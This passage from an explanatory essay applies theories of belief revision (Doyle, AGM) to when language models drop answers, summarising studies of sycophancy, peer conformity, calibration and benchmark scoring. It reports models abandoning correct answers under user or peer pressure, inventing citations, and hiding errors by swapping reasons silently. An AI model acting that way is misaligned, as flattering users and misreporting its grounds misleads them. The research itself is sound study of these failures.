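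If she does have the belief about her friends, there is such a chain. *Friends* supports *Counsellor*, which supports *Talent*, so the program keeps all three. Whether that is sensible depends on whether good counsellors can spot fake notes. The program can't determine this, because it records only which beliefs its user has linked.

It also has no degrees of belief. *Counsellor* is labelled "in" both before and after the confession, although the student has lost half her reasons for it and should be less sure. Replacing the labels with probabilities would fix this, but someone would have to supply a likelihood ratio for every link.

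Doyle used the outlist to answer Harman. The program can give every belief an extra reason whose inlist is empty and whose outlist contains the statement that someone has directly challenged the belief. It keeps each belief until a challenge arrives, as Harman recommended. Suppose *Talent* has a reason of this kind. If the program counts the experimenter's confession as a challenge only to *Score*, *Talent* stays in, much as the real students kept the belief. If it counts the confession as a challenge to *Talent* as well, and nothing else supports *Talent*, *Talent* goes out. Harman and Godden disagree about whether a debriefing challenges only *Score* or *Talent* as well.

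### Revising beliefs without recording reasons

AGM, the theory behind the rules in *AGM-Bench*, is the main formal alternative. Its contraction operation removes a belief while losing as little else as possible. Removing only that belief is often not enough, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it, and there may be several equally small changes that would prevent this. For example, someone who believes two unrelated things and has to give up the claim that both are true can drop either one.

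The theory settles such choices with epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of how reluctant the person is to give up each statement. Doyle gives an example from Gärdenfors, one of the theory's founders. Someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then gives up the belief that it is raining. Whether she should still believe in the hat depends on which of two statements she holds more firmly:

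- It is raining, or Oscar is wearing his hat.
- It is raining, or Oscar is not wearing his hat.

If Oscar wears his hat in all weathers, she holds the first statement more firmly and keeps her belief about the hat. If he wears it only because of rain, she holds the second more firmly and gives the belief up. Ranking the statements by how firmly she holds them can thus partly replace a record of her reasons. But hardly anyone could say which statement they would give up first without asking themselves why Oscar wears his hat.

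The original theory also gives odd results when people regain part of what they lost. Under its recovery rule, someone who removes a belief and then adds it back must regain everything she believed before. Suppose the student believes she got 24 right, and therefore more than half. The experimenter says he invented the score, so she gives up the belief that she got more than half right, which means she must also give up the belief that she got 24. Later an honest marker tells her that she did get more than half. The rule then requires her to believe again that she got 24, although her only evidence for that number was invented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* notes that the rule fails in closely related models built on belief bases, which are sets of beliefs that need not include everything they imply.

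Philosophers disagree about whether such problems can be fixed. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a successful theory must consider the arguments behind a person's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and their logical relations. Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, argue that the logic of rational belief revision is much weaker than people usually suppose. If they are right, a language model that breaks one of the standard rules has not necessarily reasoned badly.

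In *The dynamics of belief systems* (2011, a reprint of a 1990 paper), Gärdenfors compares the foundations and coherence theories and favors coherence. In passages that Doyle quotes, he argues that tracking the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and brings little benefit. He says people seldom learn that a justification was bad, so the vast majority of their beliefs will stay justified as long as they don't adopt beliefs without justification.

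Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared the computation needed to track reasons with the computation needed to use an entrenchment ranking. When no reason has an outlist (a list of beliefs that must be absent for the reason to hold), the time needed to relabel beliefs as held or not held grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With outlists, it can grow exponentially. But using an entrenchment ranking can also take exponential time, even if the ranking never changes, and the ranking would have to change about as often as people learned new reasons.

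Gärdenfors is probably right that withdrawn justifications are rare in everyday life, so a person who never checks her reasons will rarely go wrong as a result. That is a reason not to check constantly, but it is a weak reason not to check when someone has just told her that the evidence was invented. Doyle allowed for this difference in later work with Michael Wellman, which described a system that records its reasons but uses them to revise beliefs only when that seems convenient. Some beliefs can therefore outlast their support until the system checks them.

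## When a model should give up its answer

A language model keeps no record like Doyle's of which reasons support which answers. When someone discredits a reason, anyone judging the model's next answer has to ask three questions:

- Was the discredited reason a working reason, meaning one that helped produce the answer?
- What else supports the answer?
- How credible is the message that discredits the reason?

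The last two determine how confident the model should be, by the same calculation as for the student who half believed the experimenter's confession:

new confidence = p × confidence without the reason + (1 − p) × confidence with it

Here p is the probability that the reason is worthless. If the reason never affected the answer, the two confidences are equal and the model should keep its answer whatever p is. It should still correct its explanation, because it misinformed the user about why it gave that answer.

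### Four cases

Suppose a model says that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 and cites a journal article that doesn't exist. Thousands of texts in its training data give the same date, so it should keep the answer and withdraw the citation. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) describes a norm from the philosophy of language that requires speakers to retract an assertion that turns out to be untrue. Under this norm, the model should retract its claim that the article exists, even though the date is right.

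The invented citation is also some evidence against the answer, because a model may invent sources more often when it is guessing. Suppose it invents them for 5% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 8. A reader who was 99.9% sure of the date should still be 99.2% sure, but a reader who thought a more obscure claim was 70% likely should now think it 23% likely.

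A model should usually give up an answer that comes only from a retracted document. Suppose a user uploads a leaflet that says a new heart monitor runs for 14 days on one charge. The model would give that figure a 5% chance of being right without the leaflet and a 90% chance with it. The manufacturer then withdraws the leaflet because the battery figures were made up, and the model is 98% sure that the notice is genuine. Its confidence should fall to 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 7%. It should say that it doesn't know the battery life, not that the 14-day figure is wrong, because nothing suggests that it is. If the manufacturer had withdrawn the leaflet only because of a misprinted phone number, the battery figure would still stand.

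When a model relies on two sources and one is discredited, its confidence should fall by an amount that depends on which one it was. Suppose a museum's website and a visitor's review both say that the museum opens on Mondays, and the model would otherwise think this 50% likely. The website is nine times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, and the review three times as likely, so together they raise the probability to 96%. The probability should fall to 90% if the review turns out to be fake, and to 75% if the website does. But if the reviewer copied the website, losing the website should take the model back to 50%. The order in which the model read the sources should not matter. Igoe and colleagues test this by moving one strong finding to different positions among the same set of findings.

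The hardest case is a user who says that the evidence is false and gives no grounds. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a drug works because of a clinical trial, and would be 50% sure without it. The model assigns a 2% chance to any given trial being fraudulent. The user writes, "That trial was faked." If an ordinary user is ten times as likely to write this about a fraudulent trial as about a genuine one, the probability of fraud rises to 17%, and the model should still be 83% sure that the drug works. If the user has shown that she audited the trial, and is 500 times as likely to write this about a fraudulent trial as about a genuine one, the probability of fraud rises to 91%, and the model should be only 54% sure.

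Users often know more than the model about their own affairs. If a user says the CV she uploaded is an old draft, the model should normally accept this without proof. If she says a published trial has been retracted, the model can often check, and looking for a retraction notice would be better than accepting or rejecting the claim outright.

### Training a model to resist pressure

Developers have mostly worked on the fourth case, because models give way to users too easily. But a model trained not to give way may also ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviours separately in four small open models.

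Each model first answered a question. If its answer was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer. In another version, the user presented the note's content as their own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the user's version |
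|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies to prefer the better one. One version used pairs in which the better reply kept a right answer under pressure. Another added pairs in which the better reply accepted good evidence. The next table shows how the rates changed for Llama 3.1-8B on new questions, in percentage points. Ideally, the numbers would be negative in the "gave up" columns and positive in the "corrected" columns.

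| Questions | Resistance training: gave up right answers | Resistance training: corrected wrong answers | Combined training: gave up right answers | Combined training: corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

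On the fact-checking questions, the model lost most of its ability to use a correct reference note after resistance training. Combined training did much better, but across the four models it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The trade-off didn't appear on obscure facts, where both kinds of training made the same model better at resisting pressure and at using evidence.

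Ma and colleagues suggest that giving way and accepting evidence depend on the same parts of the model. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving way were also among the top 50 for accepting evidence. Some overlap would be expected anyway, because both kinds of message contain a new answer that the model can copy.

The test is also limited because its reference notes always support the right answer, so a model that believed every note would get full marks for updating. Some of the loss after resistance training could come from a general wariness that would help when notes are unreliable.

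### Following the group

Other models can also put pressure on a model. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, see the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, and answer again. Either all six peers gave the right answer, all six gave the same wrong answer, or three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

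| Model | Gave up a right answer, peers split | Gave up a right answer, peers all wrong | Corrected a wrong answer, peers split | Corrected a wrong answer, peers all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Average | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

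Models made harmful changes to their answers 47 points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when the peers were split. Unanimously right peers raised the rate of helpful changes by only 19 points over split peers. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the split group already gave the right answer three votes and every other answer at most one. Comparing the two unanimous conditions gives 62.9% against 51.5%. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that even this gap may partly reflect difficulty, since the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. The differences between models are more striking. Qwen2.5 followed almost any unanimous group and Gemma almost none, so neither was distinguishing good advice from bad.

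Neither of two common prompts got the models to make this distinction. Asking them to think step by step cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also made the models less likely to accept right answers. Asking them to reflect and revise cut harmful changes to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%, mostly because the models returned to their original answers.

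### Deference as a kind of updating

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* proposes an explanation for these trade-offs, which is that a model that gives way to a user is treating the user's word like any other new information in its context, but giving it too much weight. The usual explanation is that training on human approval has taught the model to please people.

If models gave way mainly to win approval, they should do so less when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false suggestion had about the same effect in both conditions. The models understood the instructions, because they responded to them in a separate task that rewarded doing so. This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting to their audience,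 although training for approval could still have created a habit of giving way that no longer depends on who sees the answer.

The researchers also compared how often models adopted answers suggested by the user and by a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model was right at first and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 27% of the trustworthy source's suggestions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 would still look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, because it adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%.

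Neither model's record looks ideal. Opus 5 barely distinguished a textbook from a user's hunch. Sonnet 5 averaged 98%, so even if it scored perfectly on the other half, it must have adopted the source's wrong answer on at least 96% of the questions it had got right. Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they lowered the trustworthy source's influence as well as the user's. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

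An experiment that changed parameters inside two small models suggests the same. In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to giving way to users. On new questions, the rate of giving way fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, while other abilities hardly changed. Zeroing 1,000 random parameters of similar size had almost no effect on giving way. But when the model was wrong and a reliable source supplied the right answer, the targeted change also reduced the model's shift towards that answer, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log odds.

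### Two views of an objection

Many developers and researchers think a model should hold firm unless someone gives it new evidence. Ma and colleagues' definition of unsupported yielding reflects this view, since it treats a plain objection as providing no new information. The opposing view is that an objection from a user, or a report from a tool, is itself evidence, however weak, and a model should give it some weight.

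Experiments that separate the effect of an objection from the effect of its content give the first view good support. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that saying "I think that's wrong" without offering another answer made models abandon right answers but fixed few wrong ones. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had repeated 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. Asking up to three more times fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%. Models also adopted wrong answers they were given, so this test doesn't show that they evaluate the answers they receive.

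An objection is evidence against an answer only if people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. In most of these experiments the researchers decide when to object, so the objection isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. Real users probably do object more often to wrong answers. Suppose they object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by three. A model that was 95% sure should still be 86% sure and keep its answer, but one that was 60% sure should drop to 33% and reconsider.

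Under both views, then, a model should hold firm when it has strong grounds for its answer. The views differ on answers that were already doubtful, where ignoring plain objections discards useful information. How much is lost depends on the users. A specialist reviewing work in her own field, for example, may rarely object unless something is wrong.

### Why calibration matters

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time (*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

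With the objection rates above, a model answering a yes-or-no question should keep its answer if it was more than 75% sure, because dividing odds of 3 to 1 by three gives even odds. This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when it says it is 95% sure. After an objection, those answers have a 44% chance of being right, so the model should give them up, but it would keep them if it relied on its stated confidence.

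A model's confidence has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to defend.

When and how researchers measure confidence also matters. Tran compared four measures of confidence in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy didn't, while the probability it assigned to its own wording often rose. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tested six models in persuasive conversations and found that asking the models how confident they were made them give up their beliefs sooner.

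In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had Gemini models write down, before they read an objection, their main claims, the checks behind them and how sure they were. The models then followed a rule to keep strongly supported claims when the objection was vague and to investigate when it was specific. The table shows results for five models reviewing 20 reports and calculations, 15 of them sound and five flawed.

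| Method | Spoiled sound work after a mistaken complaint | Fixed flawed work after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The timing made most of the difference, presumably because a complaint influences how a model judges its earlier work once it has read it. Telling the models to be stubborn worked less well. On a separate set of 476 hints, half of them mistaken, stronger instructions made the models reject more of the mistaken hints, but also more of the valid ones.

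Bui's method can also make models keep wrong answers. In a test on financial questions, smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, and sticking to it after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy. Confidence was most reliable when it came from a completed check, such as a passing software test, and concerned one specific requirement. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models. The simulated users' mistaken complaints were usually brief and vague, so more persuasive ones may be harder to resist.

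*SWAY* (2026) gives further evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. On 100 debate questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking, a method based on step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet's tendency to follow the user's wording. The model still agreed more often when given supporting evidence and less often when given refuting evidence. But debate questions have no agreed answers, so the test can't show whether the model's answers shifted by the right amount.

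### What a fair test would score

A model could score well by never changing its answer if a test counts only how often it gives in, or by always changing its answer if the test measures openness to evidence. Bui therefore averages the share of right answers a model keeps and the share of wrong answers it corrects. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, also scores justified revision separately from resistance to drift.

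Under a simple average, both of those useless models still score 50%. Scoring matched pairs of questions would be stricter. In one version of a question, the discredited source is the only support for the answer, and in the other, independent support remains. A model would get credit only if it dropped the answer in the first version and kept it in the second. A model that always keeps its answer, or always drops it, would score zero, and one that chose between the two at random, with equal odds, would score 25%.

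A model should be scored on how well its answer fits the evidence it has, not on whether the answer is true. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* recommends this standard because the model doesn't have access to the correct answer. The heart monitor might really run for 14 days, but a model that still says so after the leaflet is withdrawn is only guessing. The baseline is the same model's response to the surviving evidence alone. It should include the model's confidence as well as its answer, since in the museum case the right answer can stay "yes" while the probability falls from 96% to 75%. *BASIL* (2025) takes a related approach, adjusting a model's stated probabilities for poor calibration and then comparing how they change with how Bayes' rule says they should. It finds that giving way to a user sometimes brings a model closer to the rule, presumably when the model would otherwise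 have changed its estimate too little.

A fair test must also score whether the model reports that its grounds for an answer have changed. For the invented citation, a good reply explains that the article doesn't exist, but that the date is well established without it, so the answer stands. A model that replaces the citation without comment keeps the right answer but hides the error. A model that drops an answer and claims to have doubted it all along also hides its error.

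*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) provides part of a method for scoring this. Its rubric, for models that answer questions about images, flags reasoning that reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the image. It also flags reasoning that reinterprets the image to fit the user's belief. A full rubric would also need to check answers that stay the same, to catch a model that invents a new reason as soon as the old one fails. A grader can compare the reply with the evidence in the conversation, but testing whether the answer depends on the new reason requires an experiment that removes that reason.
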